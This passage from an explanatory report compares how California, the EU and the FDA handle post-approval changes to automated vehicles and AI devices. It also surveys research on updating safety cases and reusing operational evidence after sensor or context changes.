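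*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in a version consolidated in March 2026, is in force for fully automated vehicles in the EU. Under the EU's general type-approval law, the manufacturer must report a change to the details in its approval, and the authority that granted the approval decides whether the change calls for a revision, an extension or a new approval. Member states still control where these vehicles may operate, so operating in a new city can require local permission even when the vehicle's approval is unchanged.

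California has the most explicit list of triggers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs prior approval before it makes any of seven changes:

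- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restricted condition, such as snow or fog
- a new vehicle make or model
- different days or hours of operation

The company must submit an updated description of its safety case. For cars other than low-speed vehicles, it must also drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD, which is half the distance required for a first permit. The DMV approves the change if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

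That distance is short for measuring rare errors. If a vehicle had to brake or steer for 2,000 pedestrians per million kilometres, an invented rate, it would encounter about 80 of them in 25,000 miles. Detecting all 80 would show, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 3.7%. The rule also sets no minimum for miles in snow, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

Replacing a lidar on the same vehicle model is not one of the California DMV's seven triggers. The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies submit every modified safety case within ten business days. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies found it unclear which changes were "material" and that reporting every change could be a burden. The DMV can still ask for information at any time and restrict a fleet's area, hours or weather. But if a change is outside the triggers, the DMV may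 learn about a problem only after the vehicles are on the road.

Suppose the lidar example took place in California and the expansion was from Los Angeles to the snowy roads around Lake Tahoe. The table compares how California and the EU would treat each change on its own.

| | New lidar in the same area | Same vehicle in a snowy area | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No prior approval unless the make or model changes | Amended application for the new area and for lifting the snow restriction | The DMV |
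| EU | Report to the authority if the approved details change | Report if the approved operating conditions change, and obtain any local permission | The authority that granted the approval, and the country of operation |

California's rules may not last in this form. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed legal action, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules, according to Inside Global Tech.

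### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes before making them. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA completed its first final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan with the device, in three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
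2. A protocol that specifies the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release procedure.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans from one manufacturer's scanner. A plan could allow the program's developer to add other scanners of the same kind if a retrained version reaches a stated sensitivity on independent scans from each one and does no worse on the original scanner. The plan lets the developer release the new version without another application only if it meets both conditions. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

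A plan for vehicles could treat a lidar like a scanner. It could name a range of beam spacings, mounting positions and scan patterns, set the tests for each stratum, and require a regression test in every city already served. Before the supplier changed the part, the authority would then know what evidence the developer would produce. UN Regulation 156 partly does this by having the authority assess the manufacturer's process for managing updates, but an update that affects the approval still needs a separate decision.

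This approach suits new regions less well. An FDA plan must describe specific changes and keep the device within its intended use. A plan to "expand to colder cities" doesn't specify which signs, road users and kinds of snow the vehicle will meet. It would be more reasonable for a plan to cover another district of Minneapolis after a successful first winter, with a stated limit on how far the new district's roads and weather may differ from those of the first.

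The plan should also compare every version with the one the authority originally approved. If each update may raise the pedestrian miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, ten acceptable updates can raise it by a full point. The plan also has to limit the number of attempts to pass the test. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one of ten such models passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test recordings would increase that risk.

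Vehicles are also harder to test than a program that reads stored scans, because a detector's output affects how the car moves, which determines what its sensors record next. Replaying recordings can test the detector, but the plan would also need simulated and supervised drives to test the whole system.

### Updating the argument during operation

An assurance case written at launch becomes outdated as models, sensors and streets change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern for systems that change continually. It combines regression tests, version comparisons, incident trends and measurements with alarm thresholds, and each piece of evidence has a date and a link to the version tested. The version comparisons support a claim that the new version is as safe as the old one, which is useful only if the old version was safe enough.

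Some evidence is much harder to renew than the rest. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each piece with the effort renewal is expected to take when engineers first design the system. After a change, tools rerun the easy checks automatically, and people plan and review the difficult ones. In the lidar example, a computer could repeat a check on the planner's logic overnight, but evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis would have to wait until winter.

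Vehicles in service can also supply evidence about a component before it controls anything. In shadow mode, a new detector runs alongside the approved one and developers record its output, but the car does not act on it. *CUBICS* (2026) uses such recordings to update a separate estimate of each component's failures for each situation, such as a kind of weather or light. The separate estimates show which situations have little evidence, such as snow, even when the vehicles have driven a million kilometres in dry conditions.

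The method also accounts for uncertainty about which situation the vehicle was in. One simple approach could be to count an encounter with a 70% chance of being in heavy snow and a 30% chance of being in light snow as 0.7 encounters in heavy snow and 0.3 in light snow. This avoids assigning the whole encounter to one condition, but uncertain weather records still give weaker evidence than certain ones.

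Shadow mode still requires people to check the recordings for pedestrians that both detectors missed. Because the car ignores the new detector, the recordings also do not show what would have happened if the car had used it. In the lidar example, the cars would also need to carry the new lidar before they could test it.

### Reusing evidence from before the change

Manufacturers often sell one driving system in several vehicles, and research on software product lines aims to avoid writing a separate assurance case for each. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* analyses all the variants together and works out which parts of the argument a change affects in each. The approach suits components that are the same across vehicles. If two cars run identical detection software but have different sensor rigs, the software receives different inputs, so test results from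 one car may not hold for the other, even though both can use the same argument structure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, quantify how much old evidence is worth. They consider an unchanged vehicle that has driven without failure in autumn and winter and now enters spring and summer in the same city. An assessor states a few beliefs instead of a full probability distribution, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the data.

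In their example, the assessor is 80% confident in advance that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The target is a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, confidence in meeting the target is 84.4% without any winter scenarios and 89.9% with 1,000 of them. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving helps less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much it can help in total.

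Most of the confidence in this example comes from the initial 80%. Without that initial confidence, 200 scenarios without a failure would give only 18% confidence that the vehicle meets the target. The 90% is also a judgement. The researchers justify it by assuming that adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer, but rarer adverse scenarios can still cause more failures. If the vehicle failed in 1 of 10,000 adverse winter scenarios and 2 of 10,000 adverse summer ones, its failures in adverse conditions would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 per 100,000 scenarios overall.

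The change in the example is also from a harder season to an easier one. An assessor could hardly be 90% confident that Minneapolis in winter is no worse than Phoenix, so the Phoenix record would be much weaker evidence there. The method does not yet apply to the new lidar because it assumes an unchanged vehicle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work.
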